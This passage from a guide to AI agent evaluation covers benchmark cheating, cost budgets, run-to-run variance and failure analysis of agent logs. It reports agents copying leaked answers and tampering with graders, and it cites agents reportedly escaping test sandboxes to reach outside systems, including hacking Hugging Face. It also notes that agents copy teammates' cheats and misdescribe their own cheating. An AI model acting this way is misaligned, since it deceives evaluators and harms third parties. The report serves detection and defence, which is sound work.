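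The table also shows why removing cheated passes can make agents look too weak. Without a rule, agents passed 41.5% of trials, but only 26.1% without cheating. With the simple rule, they passed 36.0% without cheating, so in many of the trials where agents looked up an answer, they could have found it themselves. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 8 tasks without cheating when it had no rule and 20 when it had the simple rule. Each model attempted each task only once per prompt, but this increase of 12 tasks is much larger than the shift of about four that Kouremetis and colleagues estimate chance can cause.

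The UK AI Security Institute counted attempts to cheat in its hacking tests, whether or not they succeeded. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to cheat. According to a July 2026 report by the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi, the rates for the five models ranged from 7.8% of trials for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. In one case, a configuration error had made the task impossible, and the agent ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems, setting off a security alert.

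Exploit attempts were much rarer in OWE-Bench, the set of 26 commissioned engineering tasks, where Cole and colleagues found them in 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3%). No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score, because the grader runs separately with its own copy of the checking code. Eight trials with other exploits had earned some credit. The team set that credit to zero, which changed no model's rank.

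In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary work. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

### Why the rates differ so much

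Differences between models explain much of Gray Swan's range, since all the models faced the same scenarios. UK AISI found no clear trend between capability and cheating, and suggests that training methods matter more. In Cursor's tests, newer Claude models' scores fell more than older ones' when the routes were closed, while GPT models' scores generally fell less. CAISI's logs came from models of 2025 and earlier, so they are weak evidence about current ones.

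An agent's access to files and the web also affects whether it can find unintended solutions. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models in sandboxes without internet access and found exploit rates from 0% to 13.9%. In one task, the agent was supposed to extract identifiers from a large log, but o3 found a file with the finished list and copied it. Simple protections, such as removing that kind of file, cut the exploit rate by 87.7% without reducing task success. OWE-Bench's agents could search only a stored snapshot of the web, whereas Dreadnode's could look for published solutions on the live web.

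The studies also count different things:

| Study | What counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | a pass that depended on cheating | all logs |
| Dreadnode, 37.1% | a pass with any sign of cheating | passes |
| UK AISI | an attempt to go outside the task's scope or rules | all trials |
| OWE-Bench | an attempt to score without doing the intended work | all trials |
| Gray Swan | cheating, including crossing boundaries | all runs |

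Dreadnode's 78 cheated passes were 15.4% of all its trials without a rule. That is still about 50 times CAISI's 0.3% for the same benchmark, so the choice of denominator explains only a small part of the gap. Dreadnode's count also includes passes in which the agent searched for a solution but may not have found one.

Gray Swan's definition is broader still. Faisal describes an agent that deleted a file another team was using when it had to free up space in a shared cache. That is a harmful side effect, but it isn't necessarily a way to fool a grader, so a rate of 62.8% doesn't mean that 62.8% of the model's benchmark passes are false.

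Finally, CAISI and UK AISI both describe their counts as lower bounds because their automated reviewers can miss cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting shortcuts in Terminal-Bench tasks and using a program to detect when an agent takes one. This makes comparisons between models more reliable, but it can't measure how often agents find loopholes that nobody planted.

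### Possible exploits and actual ones

An agent may not have used an exploit that was available to it. Wang and colleagues built BenchJack to cheat, whereas most agents are trying to complete a task. Older scores on a benchmark therefore shouldn't be dismissed just because BenchJack reached nearly 100% on it. Finding out how much of an agent's score is false requires examining that agent's trials.

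A loophole is worth closing even if current models barely use it, because the next model may. SWE-bench Pro's leaks barely affected Claude Opus 4.6's score but raised Claude Opus 4.8's by 14 points. Wang and colleagues also cite IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers reported 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from fixes in the repository's history.

Agents can also learn exploits from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Even after an AI reviewer rejected a cheat, 34% of agents cheated. A low cheating rate for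 single agents may therefore not hold for a team that shares messages. Separate trials should never share notes or memory.

At worst, unintended solutions cause harm beyond a false score. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

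### An order for repairs

1. **Separate the grader.** Grade the finished work outside the agent's sandbox, for example by replay grading. This comes first because patches to a grader that the agent can reach are unlikely to last.

2. **Remove the answers.** Search the image for reference solutions, later commits, grading files and cached results. CAISI once found that agents had discovered a Cybench flag in a configuration file that its own team had overlooked.

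3. **Restrict the network.** Block everything the task doesn't need. If the task requires research, a dated snapshot like OWE-Bench's lets agents read the web without finding solutions published later.

4. **State the rules.** Say which sources and actions the task allows. Dreadnode's results suggest that this costs little and prevents a good deal of cheating, though it can't replace the first three repairs. The rest of the prompt matters too, since Jain reports more cheating attempts when the instructions told the model to keep working without stopping.

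5. **Attack the benchmark before release.** Tell strong agents to maximize the score without doing the work. Cole and colleagues did this for every OWE-Bench task, and also let the attackers read the grader's source code. Repeat the attack after each repair, preferably with a different model.

6. **Audit the trials.** Start with the passes, then look for failed attempts, which can reveal a route that a later model might use successfully. Don't rely on the agent's own account. In UK AISI's tests, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time when asked.

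7. **Report scores with and without disqualified trials.** State how many trials were disqualified and why, and whether they count as failures. Counting them as failures usually gives a low estimate of ability, because the agent might have succeeded honestly. For Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, it would lower the score from 87.1% to about 32%, but the model still scored 73.0% when Cursor closed the routes and ran the tasks again. If many trials are disqualified, the evaluator should repair the environment and rerun the whole benchmark, since neither of the first two figures is a good estimate of what the agent can do.

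## Setting budgets, counting costs and repeating runs

Rerunning a whole benchmark can cost thousands of dollars, so evaluators limit the length and number of trials, and both limits affect the score.

### Four ways to limit a trial

| Limit | Agents it favours | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | those that do a lot in each step, for example by batching actions or writing scripts | a step may be one click or a whole program |
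| Tokens | those that reason briefly | models split the same text into different numbers of tokens |
| Money | those with cheap models or large discounts on repeated input | a provider's price cut loosens the limit overnight |
| Wall-clock time | those with fast models, or that do several things at once | busy servers and weak machines use up the time |

Changing the step limit changed which model led on OSWorld 2.0. A token limit could matter as much on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where the Terminal-Bench team reports that Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion.

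It makes sense to enforce the limit that people will face when they use the agent, such as time if a customer is waiting or money if the agent works overnight. The other limits can be loose, since they only need to stop runaway trials. As with memory limits, the evaluator should tell the agent what the main limit is.

### Slow servers and small machines

Suppose a coding task has a limit of 15 minutes and an agent needs 100 steps to finish it. If the model takes five seconds per step and the agent's commands take three, the work takes 13 minutes and 20 seconds. If heavy traffic slows the model to seven seconds, or a weaker machine slows the commands to five, the same work takes 16 minutes and 40 seconds. The harness stops the agent at 15 minutes, and the score falls from 1 to 0 although the agent made no mistake.

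Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from February 2026, mentions that pass rates seem to vary with the time of day, probably because the model's servers respond more slowly when busy. The company hasn't measured this effect. Evaluators can guard against it by logging the time spent waiting for the model and excluding it from the time limit, or by spreading trials over several days. Terminal-Bench 4.0 instead gives every task eight hours, and leading models now rarely run out of time.

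Anthropic measured the effect of memory and processing power after noticing that its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system treated that amount as both a guarantee and a ceiling, so it killed any container that even briefly exceeded its memory limit. The leaderboard's provider tolerated short peaks.

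Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% at the strict setting to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources, and to 0.5% with no cap. Up to the threefold setting, scores changed by less than two points, which could be chance. Most of the trials that crashed would have failed anyway. But between the threefold setting and no cap, the score rose by almost four points while errors fell by only 1.6 points. Fewer crashes can't explain that rise, so the extra resources must have let agents solve tasks in ways that were impossible before. In one statistics task, some models start by installing several large Python packages, which exhausts the memory under a strict limit, while others write the mathematics themselves and need very little memory.

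Scores differed by six points between the strictest and loosest settings. In a similar test on 227 SWE-bench problems, which need fewer resources, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher ceiling for each task, far enough apart to absorb short peaks but close enough that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance would explain. It also advises being sceptical of leads below three points unless both agents ran on matching machines. The evidence comes mostly from Claude models, but Terminal-Bench 4.0 has adopted the method.

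Infrastructure problems can also force evaluators to leave out tasks. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that such problems led OpenAI to run only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for o3 and o4-mini. An agent that solves 70% of 477 tasks could have scored anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set.

### What an evaluation costs

For each agent, the cost of an evaluation is

```
cost    = tasks × trials per task × (tokens + sandbox + grading)

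tokens  = new input × its price + cached input × its price + output × its price
sandbox = hours × hourly rate
```

An evaluation of several agents costs the sum of these amounts, plus the trials that the evaluator has to repeat because something broke.

Input tokens usually account for most of the cost because most scaffolds resend the whole history at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes 1,000 tokens at step 1, 2,000 at step 2, and so on, for a total of 1,000 × n(n + 1) ÷ 2 after n steps. This total grows roughly with the square of n. After 300 steps, the history contains 300,000 tokens, but the model has processed about 45 million. Doubling the run to 600 steps raises the total to about 180 million.

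This is affordable because the provider caches (stores) input it has already processed and charges less when that input is repeated. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices per million tokens of $8 for input, $40 for output and $0.20 for cached input. The table assumes that storing new input costs 25% more than the normal input price, which is the usual rate in Anthropic's *Pricing*. It also assumes that the model writes 300 of the 1,000 tokens at each step and that the sandbox costs $0.08 an hour.

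| Part of a 300-step trial | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| 44.85 million tokens read again | $358.80 | $8.97 |
| 0.3 million new tokens | $2.40 | $3.00 |
| 90,000 output tokens | $3.60 | $3.60 |
| Two hours of sandbox time | $0.16 | $0.16 |
| Total | $364.96 | $15.73 |

For 100 tasks with five trials each, that is about $7,900 with caching and $182,000 without.

The saving depends on how long the cache lasts. Anthropic's cheapest cache lasts five minutes. If the agent runs a six-minute test suite near the end of the trial, the next step has to store the whole history again, which costs about $3. A one-hour cache costs twice the normal input price to fill. That adds $1.80 over the whole trial compared with the five-minute cache, so one such pause is enough to make it cheaper. Anthropic also offers half-price batch processing, but this suits a model judge that grades finished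 trials better than an agent that needs each response before it can act.

List prices are also a poor guide to the cost of long trials. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, 25% more than Claude Fable 5.2's price. But it charges $1 per million for cached input, and doubles both prices for requests above 272,000 tokens. The input in this example would cost about $57 with GPT-6 Astra and $12 with Claude Fable 5.2.

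### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

HAL, the Princeton leaderboard, was an early attempt to record such costs consistently. Its harness accepts any agent that provides a Python function that takes a task and returns a response. It runs trials on hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cut evaluation time from weeks to hours, and logs every model call with its token count and price. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on their 21,730 trials, an average of $1.84 each.

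Costs varied widely around that average. One run of ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, cost $13 on average, while one run of Online-Mind2Web cost over $450. The team did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online-Mind2Web because it expected a bill of about $20,000.

HAL's best-known result is that more reasoning often didn't help. Kapoor and colleagues tested 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and higher reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy than lower effort in 21 of them. The paper's abstract overstates this as "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", since some of the 21 were ties. If effort made no difference, about half of the comparisons would be equal or lower by chance, so 21 of 36 is weak evidence that more reasoning reduces accuracy. It is better evidence that the extra spending often didn't improve accuracy. The result may not hold for current models,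 because the four models tested date from 2025 and "high" effort for the Claude models meant a budget of only 4,096 reasoning tokens.

Costs have since risen for longer tasks. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of one evaluation at about $5,500 on MLE-bench and about $9,500 on PaperBench, where agents replicate 20 machine-learning papers. Claude Opus 5's run on Terminal-Bench 4.0 would have cost at least $3,250 at list prices, even if all 6.5 billion tokens had been cached input. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by FAR.AI, estimates that thorough and timely testing of new capabilities could cost millions of dollars a year. It also points out that the same capabilities soon become much cheaper to run, so a test limited to today's affordable budget can miss what many people will be able to do later.

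### Scores plotted against cost

Before HAL, *AI Agents That Matter* argued that agent evaluations must control for cost. Evaluators usually do this by plotting each agent's score against its cost and marking the agents that no other agent beats on both. The line through these agents is called the Pareto frontier.

Princeton University's *HAL* shows that ranking agents by score alone can hide large differences in cost. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, o4-mini at low effort scored 9.2% for $1.74 with a simple scaffold. With a tool-using scaffold, o3 also scored 9.2%, but for $111.11, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 7.7% for $625.13. Across the nine benchmarks, the most expensive model was on the frontier only once.

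HAL's curves also allow for a user mixing agents. Suppose one agent scores 30% for $10 and another scores 50% for $110. If each task goes to the more expensive agent with 60% probability and to the cheaper one otherwise, the expected score is 42% and the expected cost is $70. A third agent that scores 38% for $70 is therefore a poor choice, even though neither of the other two is both cheaper and better.

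Price changes can alter the frontier even when the agents stay the same. The price of o3 fell by 80% after its release. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of eight benchmarks when Kapoor and colleagues measured cost in tokens, but for only one when they measured it in dollars. Evaluators should publish token counts, with cached tokens listed separately, so that readers can apply current prices.

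A single agent can also have a cost curve. If its score is still rising at the highest budget tested, the result is only a lower bound on what the agent can do.

### One success in k trials, or k successes

Agents can behave very differently in repeated trials of the same task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a model earned no points in one run of a task and got through the first application in another before it stalled. On an expense-reimbursement task, Opus and Qwen had the same best score of 0.80, but Qwen couldn't reproduce it.

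Two measures describe repeated trials. The chance of at least one success in k trials is called pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed is called pass^k. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p and the trials are independent,

```
pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
pass^k = p^k
```

For one task with a success rate of 80%:

| Trials (k) | At least one success | All succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
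| 3 | 99.2% | 51.2% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 32.8% |
| 8 | 99.9997% | 16.8% |

Pass@k is appropriate when someone can identify a correct result and discard the rest, for example by running reliable tests on a program. If the agent works unsupervised and every failure reaches a customer, pass^k is the appropriate measure.

The evaluator doesn't know p and has to estimate both measures from c successes in m trials. Both standard estimates count the possible groups of k trials. For pass^k, the estimate is the fraction of these groups that contain only successes. With 8 successes in 10 trials and k = 5, that is 56 ÷ 252, or 22%. Calculating 0.8⁵ instead would give 33%, but this method overestimates pass^k on average because 0.8 is only an estimate of p.

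The evaluator applies these formulas to each task and then averages the results. Putting a benchmark's average score into them is a mistake, because agents with the same average can have different pass^5 scores. An agent that averages 80% could solve every task 80% of the time, which gives a pass^5 of 33%, or always solve the same four-fifths of the tasks, which gives 80%.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much results vary between runs on SWE-bench Verified. They ran three open-weight models with two scaffolds and two sampling settings, ten times each on all 500 tasks, or 60,000 trials in total. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average run, 52.9% at least once in five trials, and 15.5% in all five. If all tasks had been equally hard for it, the last two figures would have been 88% and 0.5%, so the agent solved some tasks reliably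 and others almost never.

The score of a single run depended on luck. For the same agent and settings, the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always choose the most likely next token, didn't remove the variation. Rounding and the way servers group requests still cause small differences. In one pair of runs, the model wrote the same 93 tokens and then continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. After "Let me search", the agent searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while after "Let me check", it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

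### Has reliability improved?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks from the benchmark GAIA and on the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench without known errors. It ran each task five times and scored the task's consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful trials. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one with an 80% success rate scores 0.36. The score means little without the success rate, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent.

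Consistency was low across all the models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. The overall reliability score, which also covers how well agents predict their own success and how they cope with tool errors and rephrased instructions, rose only slightly in 24 months, with a moderate rise on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Most models were already close to the maximum on tool errors and changed data formats, which left little room for improvement there and may partly explain the small overall rise. The low consistency is more worrying because, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably can be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work and still be unacceptable on its own.

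### More tasks or more repeats

With T tasks and k trials of each, the standard error of the average score is

```
SE = √( B/T + W/(T × k) )
```

B is the variance of the success rates between tasks, and W is the average variance between trials of the same task. More repeats reduce only the second part, while more tasks reduce both. For the agent with the 34.4% average, the run-to-run variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured implies that B and W are both about 0.11. A budget of 500 trials then gives:

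| Tasks | Trials per task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 2.1 points |
| 100 | 5 | 3.7 points |
| 50 | 10 | 5.0 points |

To measure how well an agent does a kind of work, an evaluator should therefore run as many different tasks as possible before repeating any. Repeats are worth more when no more good tasks exist, when the evaluator wants to measure reliability, or when two agents face the same tasks, because much of the difference in difficulty then cancels out. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with the variation typical of their data, detecting a two-point gain on the same 500 tasks takes 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point gain takes 36. Even then, the gain may not extend to other tasks.

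Five trials per task, the number in Terminal-Bench's official instructions, is a reasonable minimum for studying reliability. But it is too few to establish that an agent is reliable on any one task, because an agent with a true success rate of only 55% passes all five trials about 5% of the time.

Two agents' reliability can also be compared task by task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) counts the tasks that only one of the agents solved in every trial and applies McNemar's test, which ignores tasks where both agents had the same result. If 20 tasks favour one agent and 10 favour the other, equally reliable agents would produce a split at least that uneven about 10% of the time.

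Running a subset of the tasks saves less computation for agents than for question-and-answer tests, where researchers have cut it by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports a reduction by a factor of 2 to 3.5 from keeping only tasks that earlier agents solved 30% to 70% of the time. Such a subset can rank agents, but its average score can't be used to estimate the score on the full benchmark. It also can't show that a new agent solves a task all earlier agents failed, or fails one they all solved. A random subset avoids these biases but has a larger standard error.

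If an evaluator compares two equally good agents after each fifth of the trials and stops as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level, the chance of declaring a false winner rises to about 14%. To avoid this, the evaluator should fix the number of trials in advance or use a test designed for repeated checks. Stopping individual trials that seem stuck saves money but penalizes agents that recover late, so the evaluator should first let a sample of such trials run to the end and count how many succeed. Tasks should also run in random order, because if the short ones run first and the money runs out, the results will cover only the easier tasks.

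## Reading logs to learn why agents fail

Evaluators learn why an agent fails by reading its logs. Running more trials makes the score more precise but doesn't reveal the causes of the failures. Two agents that each fail half their tasks may need completely different repairs, and one of them may be failing only because a tool doesn't work.

### What to record

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent receives before it acts: the instruction, the scaffold's prompts and tools, and any system prompt. The benchmark, the scaffold and the model provider each supply part of this, so it is safest to store the complete request that reached the model at every step. The execution is the model's responses, its tool calls, and the results and errors that came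 back. The outputs are the reason the trial stopped, the submitted work, and the grader's input, rubric and decision.

The log should also record more about the model than its name. Kapoor and colleagues found that one provider had started serving a newer version of DeepSeek R1 under the old name, and that a routing service could send successive calls to copies of a model with different numerical precision. They also warn that agents can hit a provider's rate limit without reporting it. The grader marks these trials as wrong answers, and a reader can find the real cause only if the log includes the failed calls.

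### From reading to counting

1. Sample trials. A random sample gives an estimate of how common each problem is. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, suggest adding trials that are likely to reveal faults, such as suspiciously short successes, trials that ended near a limit, and tasks with different results on repeated attempts.
2. Read them without categories. At each point where the agent stops making progress, write a note specific to that trial, such as "took the total from the wrong row" rather than "reasoning error".
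3. Define categories. Group similar notes, and give each group a definition, an example that fits and one that doesn't. Continue until new trials no longer require new categories.
4. Have two people label the same trials independently.
5. Measure their agreement, discuss the differences and revise the definitions.
6. Give the definitions to a model reviewer, which labels the remaining trials.
7. Check the reviewer's errors by hand, on trials that nobody used to write the definitions. Include trials it didn't flag, or missed cases will stay hidden.

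The usual measure for step 5 is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

The formula can also measure agreement between a person and a model. Kirgis and colleagues checked the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench by hand and judged 25 to be faulty, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33. Their verdicts matched on 40 tasks, or 80%. Unrelated verdicts would match on 0.5 × 0.66 + 0.5 × 0.34 = 50% of tasks, so κ = (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. This is well below 0.8, above which researchers often describe agreement as almost perfect. The model found 24 of the 25 faulty tasks but also flagged nine sound ones, so it is useful for choosing which tasks a person should check, but not for removing tasks automatically.

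Dubois and colleagues had more success with a narrower question, whether an agent had refused a hacking task. A keyword search missed refusals that were worded unexpectedly, but a model reviewer matched a researcher's labels in 99.0% of 400 samples. The team then used the results to revise one definition and checked the new version against the same labels. A stricter test of the revised reviewer would need newly labelled trials.

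### MAST and other taxonomies

MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, is a widely used set of categories for teams of agents. Its developers studied seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks with six expert annotators, and refined the definitions through repeated agreement checks. The result was 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Specification issues | an agent ignores its assigned role or repeats finished steps |
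| Misalignment between agents | an agent withholds information that another one needs |
| Task verification | the team stops too early or doesn't check its result properly |

The annotators reached a kappa of 0.88. This shows that trained people can apply the definitions consistently, but not that fixing a labelled failure would have made the trial succeed.

In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) instead give each failed trial a single label, for the failure that decided the outcome. They developed nine categories and labelled 170 trials, with a kappa of 0.89 on the 30 trials used to measure agreement. In 33.3% of the failures on τ-bench's shop tasks, the agent lacked information about what the user wanted. Magentic-One, a team of agents for web and file tasks, had no failures in that category, but safety policies or access restrictions blocked it in 20.5% of its failures. Evaluators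 can borrow such categories, but they have to measure how often each one occurs on their own tasks.

A single label per trial helps a developer decide what to fix first, but it can hide causes that work together. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) therefore allows several.

### Finding the decisive error

The last visible error in a log is often a consequence of an earlier one. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call an error decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps follow correctly, would turn the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, they choose the earliest:

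```
C  = { t : correcting the action at step t turns failure into success }
t* = the smallest t in C
```

Here is an invented failure on the expense task, in a version where the website compares the dates of the claim and the receipt:

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | searches the mailbox for "cab" | no messages |
| 2 | searches for "taxi" | Monday's and Tuesday's messages |
| 3 | opens Monday's message | a receipt dated Monday, for €31.00 |
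| 4 | notes that Tuesday's taxi cost €31.00 | – |
| 5 | submits a claim for Tuesday with this receipt | error: the dates don't match |
| 6 | changes the claim's date to Monday and resubmits | claim accepted |
| 7 | reports that Tuesday's claim is filed | – |

The decisive error came at step 4, where the agent mistook Monday's receipt for Tuesday's. If it had read the date correctly, it could have opened the other message and filed the right claim. The search in step 1 also failed, but the agent fixed it in step 2. The only error message appeared at step 5, and the agent put the wrong date on the claim at step 6. Correcting step 6 would also have made the trial succeed, but step 4 came first. A developer should still look at step 6, because the agent responded to a warning by changing the data until the form accepted it.

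*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also marks an "origin", the earliest deviation that led to the failure, which can come before the decisive step. In this example, the origin could be the choice of message in step 3.

Barke and colleagues mark every failure before choosing one to blame, so that they don't blame an error the agent repaired. They describe a trial in which Zhang and colleagues' annotation blamed an early web-browsing error, but the team of agents had recovered from it by switching to a file-reading agent. The team then failed because of an invented file path. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) makes a model reviewer reread the log and check whether a later step fixed each candidate error and whether an unbroken causal path leads from that error to the failure. The reviewer must support each judgment with quotations.

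This work is slow and uncertain. Zhang and colleagues' three experts spent 84 hours on 184 failures and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best automated method they tested in 2025 identified the exact step where the failure occurred 14.2% of the time. Barke and colleagues improved on earlier methods by an average of 75% by giving the model judge a list of broken constraints. For example, when an agent reported 11 available T-shirt options, their program counted the options in the tool's response and found a different number.

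Even a careful reader of a log can only guess what would have happened if the agent had taken the correct step. To test the guess, researchers must restore the agent and its environment to the moment before the error, correct the step and continue the trial, preferably several times. Kapoor and colleagues say they didn't have the computing budget to do this.

### Model, scaffold, environment or grader

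Step 4 looks like the model's mistake, but that depends on what the model received. If the scaffold had cut the date off the receipt, the fault would lie with the scaffold. The following checks help to separate the possible sources:

| Source of the fault | Sign in the log | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | the final state meets the request, but the trial failed | have a person judge the final state, and test other correct results |
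| Environment | missing packages, timeouts or contradictory data | repeat the command by hand in a fresh sandbox |
| Scaffold | the model received something different from what the tool returned, or conflicting instructions | compare the two records, then try another scaffold |
| Model | the agent had the information and tools it needed but chose wrongly | rule out the other three, then replay the step |

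Some failures have more than one source. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) excludes trials that failed purely because of infrastructure. But if an agent keeps repeating a failed query, the paper counts every attempt after the first as the agent's error.

For τ-bench, Kirgis and colleagues wrote a rubric for deciding whether a failure is due to the agent or the benchmark. The reviewer first checks whether the agent broke the written policy or ignored the customer's main requests. If it did neither, the reviewer checks whether the answer key contradicts the policy or the database, or accepts only one of several reasonable readings. Of the 25 faulty tasks, nine had answers that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

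Removing these tasks, which made up half the benchmark, raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. Agents must therefore have passed the removed tasks in all five trials only about 1.6% of the time. The rubric covered only failures, so it could not detect faults that let agents pass undeservedly.

### What two large reviews found

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute analysed 6,390 trajectories from nine anonymised models, each of which made ten attempts at each of 71 private hacking tasks. About 30% of the trajectories from one model, B4, were unusually long, at around 800 messages. In these, 95% of the model's messages were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", usually sent through the tool for submitting answers. In the pass rate, these refusals had counted as failures to solve the task. Other models gave up more gradually, asking the user for help or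 summarising their progress instead of calling tools.

The institute's results also show why evaluators should use more than one method. A model-based scan of a small sample found almost no refusals by another model, B5, but a keyword search found a refusal phrase in 10% of B5's trajectories and a usage-policy warning in 31%.

For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues used Docent, a tool that searches trajectories for behaviour described in a rubric. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, they found eight cases in which an agent had located the benchmark's answers on Hugging Face or arXiv. In flight-booking tasks, some agents used the wrong credit card, which gets the same pass-or-fail score as making no booking.

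Across AssistantBench, CORE-Bench Hard and SciCode, agents met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. The obstacles didn't necessarily cause those failures, since almost every trial on CORE-Bench Hard and SciCode contained a failed tool call, including the successful trials. Agents that corrected an error partway through were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed, but easier tasks may also make errors easier to correct.

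Through the logs, Kapoor and colleagues discovered a more basic fault in τ-bench's official few-shot scaffold. Its worked examples included tasks from the test itself. They discarded the results of their trials with the scaffold, which had already cost about $1,000.

### How CAISI's reviewer works

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the system behind the agency's cheating counts. Each reviewer model receives three things:

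- a rubric of known cheating risks for the benchmark, with examples of what to include and exclude, and an "other" category
- the trajectory, including tool calls and their results
- the original score and the intended solution.

For each suspected case, three reviewer models each give a category, a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification and the relevant message numbers. CAISI averages the three confidence scores and reports cases that average at least 5. Averaging reduces the effect of one model's mistake, but it can exclude a real case that only one model identified. For example, scores of 9, 3 and 2 average 4.7, so CAISI would not report that case.

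Hacking puzzles hide their flags in many odd places, so a reviewer without the intended solution can mistake a legitimately found flag for a leaked one. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, reviewers also struggled to tell from the trajectory whether the agent had succeeded, so CAISI gave them the score too. It deliberately made the reviewers oversensitive at first, because people can dismiss false alarms but won't see cases the reviewers miss. Clearer task rules reduced the false alarms further.

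### Whether log analysis is necessary

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a score alone can't show whether an agent took a shortcut, ran into a broken tool or did something dangerous on the way to a correct result. They say log analysis would still be necessary with better benchmarks, because designers can't foresee everything an agent will try. The faults that survived expert review of SWE-bench Verified support this view. A success by an unexpected route can also be misleading, because a benchmark is supposed to predict performance elsewhere, and a route that depends on a leaked answer won't exist there.

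One of their examples is less convincing. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking policy about four times as often. Log analysis revealed the difference, but a grader that counted improper refunds could also have found much of it. The argument for reading logs is strongest for behaviour that doesn't change the final state, such as when an agent considers deceiving the evaluator but then answers honestly.

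Reviewers can also miss such behaviour when reading logs. If 1% of unflagged trials contain a problem, a random check of 100 has a 37% chance of finding none. An agent's confident account of work it didn't do can mislead reviewers, so they need the tool results and, where possible, the final state. Dubois and colleagues report that some reviewers cite content that isn't in the log, or start doing the agent's task instead of judging it. Requiring reviewers to quote the log and clearly marking where the trajectory begins and ends reduce these errors.

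An agent's intentions are harder to check, especially when the provider hides the model's reasoning. In the UK study, more than 75% of B5's messages contained no commentary. A reader who sees only tool calls may be unable to tell a mistake from a deliberate shortcut.

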